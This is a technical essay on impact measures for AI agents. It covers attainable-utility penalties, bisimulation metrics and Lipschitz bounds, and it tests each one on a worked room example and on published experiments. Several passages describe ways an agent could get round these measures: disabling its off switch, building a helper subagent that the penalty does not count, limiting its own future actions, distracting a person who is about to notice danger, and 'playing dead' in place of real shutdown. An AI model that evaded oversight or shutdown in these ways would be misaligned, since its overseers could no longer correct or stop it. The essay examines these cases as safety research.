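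The remaining step is to show that different points are never at distance 0. Raising the reward in a state s by a tiny amount increases the value of s more than the value of a different state s′, because an agent starting at s′ needs at least one step to reach s, and discounting shrinks the reward it earns there. So the two values can be equal only for exceptional reward functions, which have total probability 0 under a continuous distribution. Turner relies on a lemma that extends this to distributions over states.

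A finite list of rewards generally gives only a pseudometric, since two states may have the same value for every reward on the list. Even a list that distinguishes all the states can fail to distinguish distributions over them. Suppose one agent flips a coin and ruins either both the vase and the record or neither, while another flips a coin to choose which one to ruin. Each object survives with probability ½ in both cases, so if the list has one reward for the vase and one for the record, the distance between the two distributions is 0.

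The formula can also miss changes that involve chance, because it averages over outcomes before taking the absolute value. If the only auxiliary reward is the size of the owner's savings, staking them all on a fair double-or-nothing bet is at distance 0 from leaving them in the bank. To count such gambles, a designer can instead average the distances between individual outcomes, which Turner proves is never smaller than the original distance.

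### How far apart two states can be

Values range from 0 to 1/(1 − γ), so Turner also defines a version multiplied by 1 − γ, which lies between 0 and 1. All the distances below use this scaling.

He also proves an upper bound. Let $f^{\pi,s}$ be the discounted number of visits that policy π makes to each state when it starts from s. If rewards lie between b and c, then before scaling

$$d_{AU}(s,s') \le (c-b)\,\max_\pi TV\big(f^{\pi,s}, f^{\pi,s'}\big),$$

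where TV is half the sum of the absolute differences in visits. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is its visits to each state times the reward there. Both starting points have the same total number of visits, so any surplus in some states matches a shortfall in others. The worst a reward function can do is pay c for the surplus and b for the shortfall.

A corollary gives the same bound for the difference in average optimal value, $|E_R[V^*_R(s)] - E_R[V^*_R(s')]|$, because the absolute difference between two averages is never larger than the average absolute difference. Turner measures an agent's power by how well it can do on average over many rewards, so a small attainable utility distance implies a small change in the agent's power. The converse is false, since gains on some rewards can offset losses on others.

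In the room, the upper bound is too loose to distinguish moving the box from breaking the vase. The maximum includes the policy of doing nothing forever, under which a moved box never returns to its original place, so the bound is 1 for both actions. The bound is more informative when two states must lead to the same future. If they differ for only one step, their scaled distance is at most 1 − γ, whatever rewards the designer picks. With γ = 0.9, an event whose effects vanish after one step produces a scaled distance of at most 0.1, however harmful it is.

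### Three rewards in the room

Suppose the owner of the room chooses three auxiliary rewards. The first gives 1 per step while the vase is intact, the second while the box is on the left, and the third while the record is private. With γ = 0.9, the scaled value of each is 1 at the start.

Breaking the vase permanently lowers the vase reward's value from 1 to 0. Moving the box lowers the box reward's value only to 0.9, because the agent misses one step of reward and can then move the box back. The table gives the change in each value and the average change.

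| What the agent has done | Vase | Box | Record | Distance, all three rewards | Distance without the record reward | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved the box | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Broken the vase | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Disclosed the record | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 | 0 | 50 |
| Broken the vase and disclosed the record | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 52 |

With all three rewards, L is 0.333/0.1, or about 3.3, and K is 50/0.333 = 150. Their product is 500, as it was for the better feature distances. This distance improves on relative reachability because permanent losses add up. In a room with a hundred vases and one reward for each, breaking the hundredth vase adds as much to the distance as breaking the first.

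If the owner forgets the record reward, disclosure is at distance 0, just as it would be if a feature were missing from a weighted list. But a reward can cover things the owner never listed. If one of the rewards were for keeping the trust of the owner's clients, and the agent's model predicted how they would react, disclosure would be at a distance above 0 even without its own reward.

### What a small distance promises

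Suppose that the designer gives N auxiliary rewards equal weight and that one of them, $R_j$, is the true reward. The distance d is the sum of N changes in value, divided by N. None of the changes is negative, so no single one can exceed the sum:

$$\big|V^*_{R_j}(s) - V^*_{R_j}(s')\big| \le N d.$$

If the designer later switches the agent to the true reward, the highest value it can achieve will have dropped by at most N times the distance, where N is the number of rewards. With three rewards and a distance of 0.01, the loss is at most 0.03. With a thousand rewards and a distance of 0.001, the loss is at most 1, which is the whole range, so the bound gives no guarantee. A better proof could not tighten it, because the loss can reach 1. If just one reward in a thousand concerns the record, disclosure is at distance 0.001 and destroys all of that reward's value.

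A stricter cap makes the guarantee meaningful but may stop the agent from doing its task. To keep the loss on each of a thousand rewards below 0.05, the cap must be 0.00005. Moving the box changes one reward's value by 0.1, so its distance is 0.0001, which is over the cap. Raising γ to 0.99 reduces that distance to 0.00001, which allows the agent to move the box.

Weighting the goals also helps. If the true reward has weight w, the loss is at most d/w, so the designer can give more weight to the goals whose loss would harm the owner most. Using the largest change instead of the average removes the factor N. But once one goal is completely lost, the largest change is already 1, so further losses don't increase the distance.

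These bounds hold only if the list includes the true reward itself, not just its parts. Suppose the owner has £200, and the list has one reward for owning a £100 lamp and another for owning a £100 chair. If the agent wastes £100, the owner can still buy either one, so the distance is 0. But if the true goal is to own both, the owner can no longer buy both. If the true reward is not on the list but some listed reward is within ε of it in every state, the loss is at most Nd + 2ε.

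With a continuous distribution over rewards, the distance bounds only the average change. By Markov's inequality, a distance of 0.001 means that at most 1% of reward functions, by probability, have changed in value by more than 0.1. That would be reassuring if the owner's true reward were drawn at random from the distribution. But if the distribution picks each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, only one reward function in a hundred million is within 0.1 of "vase intact" in every state of the eight-state room. The average change could therefore be tiny even if that goal and all the reward functions close to it became unattainable.

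Like relative reachability, the bound misses temporary harm even where it works, because it covers only what the agent could achieve from now on.

### Rewards drawn at random

Random rewards are convenient because nobody has to think of goals, but they give an odd measure of accumulated damage. When γ is close to 1 and the agent can stay in any state it reaches, its scaled value is close to the highest reward among the states it can reach. The expected maximum of m independent uniform rewards is m/(m + 1). In the room, this expected maximum is 8/9 at the start and 4/5 after the agent breaks the vase or discloses the record. Either act therefore changes the world by a distance of about 0.089, while moving the box changes it by a distance near 0.

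In a room with a hundred vases, however, breaking the first one adds only about 10⁻³⁰ to the distance, because so many states remain reachable that one of them is almost certainly nearly as good as the best state lost. After the agent has broken ninety, the distance is still only about 0.001, while breaking the last vase adds 0.167 by itself. Relative reachability has the opposite fault, since it increases with the first few losses and barely changes after that. Using one reward per vase avoids both problems, but someone has to think of including the vases when choosing the rewards.

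Sampling also adds error. Turner uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the chance that the average over n sampled rewards is off by ε or more. With 30 rewards, the error bound at 95% confidence is still about 0.25, almost three times the distance of a broken vase in the eight-state room.

### Five gridworlds

The 2019 experiments used random rewards in worlds with a few dozen states and one possible side effect each. Turner and colleagues named the worlds after the properties they test:

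- *Options*: the agent shouldn't push a crate into a corner where nobody can get it out.
- *Damage*: it shouldn't bump into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- *Correction*: it shouldn't disable an off switch that would otherwise shut it down after two steps.
- *Offset*: it should rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and not put it back.
- *Interference*: it shouldn't stop a pallet that is on its way to a person.

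They then changed one design choice at a time. The full version of AUP compares acting with doing nothing at each step (stepwise inaction), counts gains as well as losses, and uses a perfect model of the world to look nine steps ahead. "Pass" means the agent achieved the best possible outcome.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
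| AUP without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting state as baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction as baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The experiment mostly compares baselines and ways of treating gains, so the table doesn't show that attainable utility is a better distance than relative reachability. Relative reachability was run with inaction as the baseline, counting only losses, and with a discount of 0.996. AUP also fails Offset when its baseline is inaction, and it also fails Correction when it counts only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests with stepwise inaction and absolute differences, and they note that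 its undiscounted version had already passed the vase test.

The agent without a model failed Correction for a different reason, which matters when the distance is computed one step at a time. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays switched on. If the agent does nothing now, it can still disable the off-switch on the next step, so disabling it immediately changes the attainable value by only 1. Looking ahead to the moment when doing nothing would have led to shutdown gives the difference between staying on and being shut down, which is 1/(1 − γ), or 250.

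About five random rewards were enough to avoid the side effect in Options. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the best values for different goals tend to rise and fall together. If that is generally true, a small distance gives some information even about goals that aren't on the list, which the N-reward bound doesn't cover.

### SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, the game with living patterns described earlier, which has billions of states. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number. That number served as the only auxiliary reward, so nobody had to design one. A second network learned Q-values for this reward over a million steps, and the agent then trained for 3.9 million steps on the game's reward minus the AUP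 penalty.

Their comparison was with the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty. Side effects were again damage to green patterns.

| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Game reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Create patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

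These were good results for 2020, because earlier tests had used only tiny worlds. But a much simpler distance, the number of cells that differed from the starting state, did surprisingly well when Turner and colleagues used it as the penalty. In the three tasks without random new cells, it prevented side effects about as well as AUP or better, though the agent earned less reward. In the fourth task, the agent usually earned no reward, because the world kept changing by itself and the agent wandered erratically. So attainable utility was most useful in a world that changes by itself, where a plain comparison with the starting state makes least sense.

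The results don't support a guarantee. The N-reward bound doesn't apply because the single auxiliary reward isn't the true one, and the learned Q-values only approximate the best ones. The agents also played the same levels they had trained on. Turner and colleagues again suggest correlation as the explanation, since destroying patterns probably lowers the best value for many goals at once. This is plausible when the agent moves among physical obstacles. But disclosing a record may leave an agent's other abilities unchanged, and then a reward learned from the agent's surroundings would miss the disclosure.

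Turner lists several unexplained results on his page about the SafeLife paper, including why one auxiliary reward was enough and why AUP did better on what looked like the hardest task. He also says he remains "somewhat pessimistic" about limiting the impact of artificial general intelligence directly in this way.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions.

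### The scaling term and useful change

Dividing by SCALE makes the penalty depend on choices that should be irrelevant. In the room, with the three rewards above, breaking the vase gives a ratio of 0.3. If the designer adds 1 to every auxiliary reward in every state, the goals stay the same, but SCALE doubles and the ratio falls to 0.15. If the agent has instead already disclosed the record, SCALE is smaller and the ratio for breaking the vase rises from 0.3 to 0.45.

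Turner and colleagues prove that such shifts have no effect if SCALE is the penalty of a reference action, but the method then depends on how harmless that action is. They suggest starting with a large λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. The 2020 paper drops SCALE and divides the penalty by the number of rewards instead. For a Lipschitz guarantee, the factor 1 − γ is the better choice because it is the same in every state. Dividing by a quantity that varies between states can break symmetry and the triangle inequality.

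A second complaint is that AUP penalizes improvement, as relative reachability does when it counts gains. Turner and colleagues admit that this "seems confusing", since nobody minds an agent getting better at the right goal. They penalize gains anyway because a penalty on losses alone leaves the agent free to disable its off switch.

That is a good reason to count gains when the agent could plausibly resist its operators, but not in every case. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses a version that averages only the negative changes. This one-sided distance still obeys the triangle inequality, and the N-reward bound still covers losses. For a repair robot with a reliable off switch, the one-sided distance is more suitable than the symmetric one.

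### The agent's power and other people's

Like relative reachability, AUP protects the agent's abilities and not its owner's. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) repeats this criticism, calling the protected futures "the agent's own options". If the rewards depend only on the balance of the owner's bank account, secretly changing the password is again at distance 0.

The obvious remedy is to measure what people can attain. A commenter on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), which Turner posted under his pen name, objected that the agent would then need a detailed understanding of human values. Turner agreed that inferring the impact on people directly looks hard, but said that the approach he considered most promising doesn't require it. He argues that agents with the wrong goals have an incentive to do catastrophic damage mainly because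 power helps them reach those goals, and that if the agent can't gain power, people keep theirs, whatever they value.

Measuring world change by attainable utility addresses concerns about catastrophe better than concerns about ordinary harm. An agent can lock one person out of one account without gaining much power, so a Lipschitz guarantee on the agent's attainable utility would allow it at any L.

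Measuring people's prospects creates a different problem if the agent relies on what people believe they can attain. Another commenter pointed out that deceiving someone can raise their estimate. TurnTrout added the example of a driver about to realize that his car is heading for a cliff. Realizing this would lower his estimate, so the agent has a reason to distract him. TurnTrout concluded that the definitions weren't yet good enough to use as an explicit objective.

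### Helpers and self-imposed limits

Stuart Armstrong raised a more technical objection: an agent can build a second agent, or *subagent*, whose abilities the penalty does not count. His example in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* is a robot that earns its reward when any robot presses a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Some squares along the way permanently give a robot the power to teleport. The only auxiliary reward is for standing on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach, so moving towards a teleporter raises the attainable value and moving away lowers it.

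With a heavy penalty, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always keeping the same distance from the nearest teleporter. But if it can build a helper out of nearby parts, it does better by building one and then doing nothing forever while the helper goes to a teleporter and presses the blue button. Building the helper doesn't move the robot, so the robot's own attainable value stays the same, and doing nothing has no penalty under stepwise inaction.

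The same trick works in the room if the agent can build a device that breaks the vase after two steps unless someone presses a stop button. Building the device has distance 0 because, once it is running, an agent that wanted the vase intact could still keep it intact by pressing the button. The agent then does nothing. Its action at each later step is compared with doing nothing, so the distance is 0 every time, including at the step in which the vase breaks.

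We can detect this device by looking ahead to what happens if the agent stays inactive, because the vase breaks in that future. Looking ahead under some other fixed policy can fail. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong describes a helper that protects the robot's attainable value as long as the robot follows the policy used in the calculation. The robot then does something else, which frees the helper to act. An agent can also lower the penalty without a helper by restricting its own future actions, since the penalty depends on what the agent could do later. For instance, a robot that disables its own steering can go straight past a button without ever gaining the ability to press it.

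Turner had written in reply to the earlier post that the agent can make the formal measure of its power differ from its actual power. He called solving this "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement".

The baseline determines how much of the objection applies to a guarantee. When the baseline is inaction from the start and the limit is on losses, Armstrong finds that a helper doesn't defeat the penalty, because the agent must still be able to achieve as much as before, by itself or by ordering the helper. In the room, the device then registers a distance of 1/3 once the vase breaks, if the vase reward is on the list. A limit on gains is easier to evade under the same baseline, as it is with relative reachability.

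## Deriving a distance from rewards and dynamics

Attainable utility compares two states by the best scores an agent could get from each. A related family of distances uses the immediate reward and where each action leads. These distances can supply K, the most harm that can result per unit of outcome distance. Suppose a reward function captures what the owner cares about, and the harm of a change is the drop in $V^*$, the best expected discounted total of that reward. Then K is the Lipschitz constant of $V^*$. A designer can choose a state distance and calculate this constant, or construct the distance so that the constant is 1.

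### Calculating the constant

Choose a distance d on states. Assume that, for every action, the rewards in two states differ by at most $L_r$ times their distance, and that the Wasserstein distance between the next-state distributions is at most κ times their distance. If γκ is below 1, then

$$|V^*(s) - V^*(t)| \le \frac{L_r}{1-\gamma\kappa}\, d(s,t).$$

*Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (Zhang, Imani and Lan, 2026) states this result and uses it to bound how much optimal values change as an environment drifts.

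The derivation of the constant adds one time step at a time. With one step left, the value is the reward, so its constant is $L_r$. If the value with n steps left has constant C, its expected value after an action differs between the two states by at most C times the Wasserstein distance, which is at most κC times d. With n + 1 steps left, the constant is therefore at most $L_r + \gamma\kappa C$. Picking the best action doesn't increase it, because the largest of several numbers can't change by more than the largest change in any one of them. The constants are thus $L_r$, $L_r(1+\gamma\kappa)$, $L_r(1+\gamma\kappa+(\gamma\kappa)^2)$ and so on, which are the partial sums of a geometric series that adds up to the formula.

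The sum is very sensitive to κ. The table uses $L_r$ = 1 and γ = 0.99.

| κ | γκ | Constant for $V^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.891 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 1.005 | 0.99495 | 198 |
| 1.01 | 0.9999 | 10,000 |
| 1.02 | 1.0098 | no bound |

Raising κ from 1 to 1.01 increases the constant from 100 to 10,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no two values can differ by more than 100, so a constant of 10,000 is informative only for states less than 0.01 apart.

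Once γκ reaches 1, the series has no finite sum and the argument gives no bound. A bound may still exist, since a reward that is the same everywhere gives every state the same value whatever κ is. But $V^*$ may also have no finite Lipschitz constant. For example, a leak might double in size at each step until it reaches size 1, and reduce the reward by its current size at every step. Here κ is 2, and with γ = 0.9, γκ is 1.8. A leak that starts at size 0.001 reduces the total discounted reward by about 3.9, and one a thousand times smaller still reduces it by about 1.4. The reduction per unit of initial size is about 4,000 in the first case and 1.4 million in the second, and it keeps growing as the initial leak shrinks.

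In the eight-state room, let the reward be 1 for each step with the vase intact, plus 1 for each step with the box on the left, and let γ be 0.9. If distance is the number of changed features, then $L_r$ is 1, and κ is also 1 because a difference between two copies of the room can persist forever. The constant is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Breaking the vase lowers the optimal value by exactly 10, so no smaller constant would work. Moving the box off the left lowers it by only 1, because the agent can move it back.

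The results so far assume an agent that acts optimally. For a fixed policy π, *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro, 2021) gives the stricter condition that γκ(1 + $L_\pi$) must be below 1, where $L_\pi$ is the policy's Lipschitz constant. In the room example, $L_\pi$ would have to be below about 0.11. A thermostat that switches on at exactly 18 degrees has no finite $L_\pi$ if the designer measures distance in degrees. So this method usually can't give a bound for agents that switch abruptly between actions.

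### Building the distance from the reward

The *bisimulation metric* avoids the need for κ. Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup introduced it in 2004 to measure how nearly two states are bisimilar, meaning that the same actions bring the same rewards and lead to equivalent states. Its equation is

$$d(s,t) = \max_a \Big( |R(s,a) - R(t,a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot|s,a),\, P(\cdot|t,a)\big) \Big),$$

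where R is the reward, P gives the next-state probabilities, and $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance computed with d itself. Despite its name, the bisimulation metric is generally only a pseudometric.

Since d appears on both sides, a program starts with d = 0 everywhere and applies the equation repeatedly. In the room, the distance between the starting state and the state with the broken vase is 1 after the first pass, because only the difference in reward counts. On the second pass, the action that gives the largest distance is to do nothing, which leaves the vase intact in one room and broken in the other, so the distance is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. With further passes, it approaches 10.

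*A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) proves that the error after n passes is at most $\gamma^n \bar R/(1-\gamma)$, where $\bar R$ is the largest difference in reward. Bringing this bound below 1% of the largest possible distance takes 44 passes when γ = 0.9 and 459 when γ = 0.99.

The same passes prove that optimal values differ by no more than the distance. Let $V_n$ be the best value with n steps left and $d_n$ the distance after n passes. Both are 0 at n = 0. Suppose that $|V_n(s) - V_n(t)| \le d_n(s,t)$ for every pair of states. For any action, match the two next-state distributions in the cheapest way. Each matched pair differs in value by at most $d_n$, so the expected values differ by at most the Wasserstein distance under $d_n$. Then

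$$|V_{n+1}(s)-V_{n+1}(t)| \le \max_a \big(|R(s,a)-R(t,a)| + \gamma W_{d_n}\big) = d_{n+1}(s,t).$$

Letting n grow gives $|V^*(s) - V^*(t)| \le d(s,t)$, a Lipschitz bound with constant 1.

The earlier formula couldn't have produced this bound. If two states have the same immediate rewards but different futures, the equation makes the Wasserstein distance between their next-state distributions as large as d/γ. So κ can be as large as 1/γ, and the earlier formula gives no bound when γκ = 1. The bisimulation metric still gives one because d limits the sum of the reward term and the future term, whereas the earlier method limits each separately.

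### Reversible changes and missing rewards

The bisimulation metric compares the effects of the same action in both states. A variant, the *lax bisimulation metric*, instead pairs each action in one state with the most similar action in the other.

| What the agent has done | Bisimulation distance | Lax bisimulation distance | Drop in $V^*$ | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved the box | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
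| Broken the vase | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Disclosed the record | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Broken the vase and disclosed the record | 10 | 10 | 10 | 52 |

The bisimulation metric puts a room with a moved box as far from the original room as one with a broken vase. It compares the same action in both rooms and takes the worst case, which here is doing nothing, because the box then stays in the wrong place forever. The lax version can pair doing nothing in the original room with moving the box back in the other, so only one step of reward is lost and the distance is 1. The lax version is clearly better for an impact guarantee that should tolerate reversible changes.

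The reward doesn't depend on the record, and disclosing the record doesn't affect anything the reward does depend on, so both versions assign distance 0 to the states with and without disclosure. The proof still holds because the two states have the same value under this reward. But if the owner cares about the record, there is no finite K for the harm they care about.

This insensitivity is useful for training agents efficiently. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) describes an environment with a television playing static in the background, and a simpler one without the static. It counts the simpler one as a perfect simulator because every policy has the same value in both. This is sensible when the reward is right, but an impact measure is supposed to protect against a reward that leaves out something important.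 The bisimulation metric ignores whatever the reward leaves out, just as it ignores the static.

### Which distances work for which values

Le Lan and colleagues compare state distances by which value functions are Lipschitz under each one. The table gives their main results. $Q^*$ is the best achievable value after a given first action, and $Q^\pi$ is the value after that action if the agent then follows policy π. Computing times are for n states and m actions, and leave out logarithmic factors and the dependence on the desired accuracy.

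| Distance between two states | Values it makes Lipschitz | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 if identical, otherwise 1 | every bounded function | n |
| Always 0 | only functions that are constant | constant |
| 0 if bisimilar, otherwise 1 | $Q^*$ | mn³ |
| Bisimulation metric | $Q^*$ | mn⁵ |
| Bisimulation metric for one policy π | $Q^\pi$ | n⁵ |
| Lax bisimulation metric | $V^*$ | m²n⁵ |
| Largest difference in $Q^*$ for any action | $Q^*$ | mn² |
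| Largest difference in $Q^\pi$ for any action and policy | $Q^\pi$ for every policy | possibly NP-hard |

If a distance gives a Lipschitz bound on $Q^*$, it gives the same bound on $V^*$, but the reverse can fail. In the room, doing nothing for one step is worth 20 from the start and 18.1 with the box moved. These values differ by 1.9, while the lax distance between the two states is 1, so the Lipschitz constant of 1 for $V^*$ does not hold for $Q^*$.

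Le Lan and colleagues show that the value function can be discontinuous if designers put two states at distance 0 when their values differ by less than some tolerance, and at distance 1 otherwise. Two states at distance 0 can still have slightly different values, so no finite Lipschitz constant works.

Le Lan and colleagues also tested six distances on 100 randomly generated MDPs with 200 states and 5 actions each. Given the optimal values of some states, they estimated each other state's value from its nearest neighbour. The lax metric gave the smallest errors for $V^*$ but didn't work for $Q^*$. The original bisimulation metric did poorly overall, which they attribute to its tendency to keep states apart.

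The bisimulation metric can also put states too close together if the agent isn't optimal. Suppose a badly trained agent does nothing while the record is private but breaks the vase as soon as the record is public. Its total reward is 20 from the start state but only 11 from the state after disclosure. The bisimulation distance between those states is still 0, because an optimal agent would ignore the record.

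A bisimulation metric for that agent's own policy would detect the difference, but it can miss others. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states in which the policy chooses between different actions, with an even chance of a reward of 0 or 1 in each state. The usual definition compares only average rewards, so the two states are at distance 0. The paper's revised definition averages the absolute difference in reward over independently drawn actions, so the distance is positive, and it still bounds the difference in value.

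The revised version doesn't suit an impact guarantee, though. Two independent reward draws in one of those states differ half the time, so the state's distance from itself is at least 0.5. An agent that does exactly what the baseline does would then have action distance 0 but a positive outcome distance, so no L would satisfy the guarantee.

### Comparing the model with the world

A designer computes these distances in a model of the environment, which is never exactly right. Tao and colleagues extend the bisimulation metric to states in two different MDPs by using each MDP's rewards and transition probabilities in the equation. They prove that the extended distance is symmetric, obeys a triangle inequality across three MDPs, and still bounds the difference in optimal value.

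They also bound the distance between a state in the model and the same state in the real environment. If both have the same rewards, and the transition probabilities differ by at most TV in total variation, this distance is at most

$$\frac{\gamma \bar R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, TV.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and transition probabilities off by 0.01, this is 0.9, and the largest possible distance is 10. By the triangle inequality, the real distance between two states is at most the distance in the model plus 1.8, which is still a usable bound. With γ = 0.99, the same modelling error gives 99 when the largest possible distance is 100, so we can't use the model to certify anything.

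### Shutdown and playing dead

A metric between MDPs can also help determine whether an agent that is safe in testing stays safe in a slightly different environment. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) study this question for one kind of safety, that the agent shuts down. They designate some states as safe, such as those where the agent has switched itself off, and assume that an agent can't leave them.

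Their theorem covers policies that are nearly optimal for a known reward. Suppose that in the original environment every policy within ε of the best value reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average. Then, in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best value reaches a safe state in at most N + 1 steps on average, as long as no unsafe state in the new environment is very close to a safe one. Two environments are similar if each state in either one has a close counterpart in the other, as measured by the bisimulation metric between them.

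The last condition is essential. Gunter and colleagues construct an environment in which every route to the off state leads instead to a lookalike that pays almost nothing. From the lookalike, the agent can choose an action that returns it to normal operation with a small probability δ at each step. They call this "playing dead". If they scale distances to lie between 0 and 1, and normal operation is at distance 1 from being off, the lookalike's distance from the real off state is

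$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma+\gamma\delta}.$$

With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.001, this is about 0.01. The agent seems to be off for about a thousand steps and then starts up again. Making δ smaller brings the two environments arbitrarily close, but nearly optimal policies still never reach the real off state.

In Gunter and colleagues' construction, no policy can reach the real off state, because every route to it now leads elsewhere. They compare this to deception, but it is closer to a miswired off switch. If both states were reachable, an optimal agent would have a reason to prefer the lookalike, since returning to work has some value and staying off has none.

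The example shows a weakness of any discounted outcome distance. With γ = 0.9, a difference that appears after a thousand steps has almost no weight. Raising γ to 0.9999 puts this lookalike at about 0.91, but a lookalike that the agent leaves only once in a million steps is still at about 0.01. Setting γ = 1 doesn't solve the problem, because the reward term in the scaled equation has weight 1 − γ and disappears. Then d = 0 everywhere satisfies the equation, and since the definition takes the smallest solution, all states are at distance 0. A designer who cares about the distant future should therefore keep γ slightly below 1 and treat permanent shutdown as a separate requirement.

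The theorem also leaves out a lot that matters in practice. Gunter and colleagues point out that "sufficiently similar" may mean extremely similar, and that an agent may resist shutdown for a while before complying. Their definition also counts an environment as safe if every action has a small chance of ending in shutdown, no matter what else the agent does.

### Language models

The bisimulation metric is impractical for language models because it needs a reward function and a calculation over every pair of states. Gunter and colleagues use a different distance for these models. A state is the model's embedding of the text so far (a list of numbers inside the network that represents the text), together with facts about the world that are not available to the model. An action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The distance between two environments is the sum of how far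 the embeddings move and how much the transition probabilities change, with the first term multiplied by half the number of states and by a bound on how fast the model's output changes with its input.

They prove that, for small enough changes, the probability of eventually shutting down falls by less than B times the size of the change, where

$$B = \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\Big)\, |S_{\text{safe}}|.$$

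Here $|S_{\text{safe}}|$ is the number of safe states, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the other states from which shutdown is still possible. Roughly, λ is the long-run probability of staying among those states for another step. This is a local, one-sided Lipschitz bound, since the probability of shutting down can jump up but not down. With λ = 0.99 and a single safe state, B is 10,100, so a change of 0.00001 could lower the probability by 0.1.

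A conversation has so many possible states that even slight changes in wording could exceed that. Gunter and colleagues concede that the bound may be too weak to use. They also expect it to get worse as models improve, because more capable models are better at distinguishing tests from real use, so their embeddings of the two will be further apart. The embedding distance at least lets developers measure whether this is happening.

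### Several candidate rewards

A designer who doesn't trust a single reward can list several candidates, $R_1$ to $R_N$, and use the largest difference at every step:

$$d(s,t) = \max_{a,\,i}\Big(|R_i(s,a)-R_i(t,a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot|s,a),\, P(\cdot|t,a)\big)\Big).$$

This distance is at least as large as the bisimulation metric for each candidate reward, so every candidate's optimal value is Lipschitz with constant 1. Averaging the metrics over N rewards guarantees only a constant of N for each. Le Lan and colleagues similarly take the maximum over policies, which gives every policy's value a constant of 1.

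The constant is also 1 for any weighted average of the candidates, because a weighted average of differences can't exceed the largest of them. If the true reward is a weighted sum instead, the constant is at most the sum of the weights.

This doesn't always work if the designer computes a separate metric for each candidate and then takes the maximum. In the earlier example, one agent flips a coin to ruin either both the vase and the record or neither, and the other flips a coin to choose which one to ruin. Both separate distances are 0, as the attainable utility distance was. Now suppose the true reward is the average of the two candidates, and each agent can accept compensation worth ½ under either candidate. After the first agent's flip, the best it can get per step is 1 if neither was ruined and ½ if both were, an average of ¾. After the second agent's flip, the best is always ½, so the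 two situations have different values even though the distance between them is 0.

In the room example, suppose there are three candidate rewards, one each for the vase, the box and the record. Every change then has a distance of 10, so the distance now registers disclosure of the record. L is 10/0.1 = 100. With the owner's harms, K is 52/10 = 5.2, because the distance for breaking the vase and disclosing the record together is no larger than for either alone. The product of L and K is 520, slightly worse than the 500 that the better feature distances gave.

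Adding candidate rewards can only increase the distance. If the list contains every possible reward between 0 and 1, then for any two different states, some reward is 0 in one and 1 in the other. In the room, all different states are then at distance 10 from one another, so a cap that forbids publishing the record also forbids moving the box. A short list of rewards, each for something the owner would mind losing, is more useful, and the lax version of the distance keeps a moved box at 1.

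## Checking that the bound is not trivial

A designer can get a Lipschitz constant of 1 for almost any system by choosing suitable distances, such as an action distance computed from predicted outcomes, so the constant alone is not reassuring. A reviewer can catch most such cases by comparing the bound with the largest possible change, asking how the designer built the distance, and changing the units.

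### Compare the bound with the largest possible change

Suppose the designer lets the agent take actions up to a distance ε from the baseline. The guarantee then limits the outcome distance to Lε. Let D be the largest distance from the baseline outcome to any state in the model. If Lε is at least D, the bound is trivial because every state satisfies it.

D should be calculated from the states themselves, not taken from the formula's theoretical maximum. Relative reachability can't exceed 1, but in the eight-state room its undiscounted version never exceeds 0.75, the value after both permanent changes. L is 5 there, so Lε reaches 0.75 when the agent may spend 0.15 units of effort, and from that point the bound excludes nothing. A reviewer who compared Lε with 1 would wrongly think that the bound still excluded some outcomes for budgets between 0.15 and 0.2.

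The bound with L = 1 is trivial when the designer combines the same-or-different action distance with an outcome distance that never exceeds 1. If the agent takes the baseline action, the outcomes are the same and both sides of the inequality are 0. If it takes any other action, even burning down the building, the right-hand side is 1 and the left-hand side is at most 1. The inequality therefore holds for every agent in every environment.

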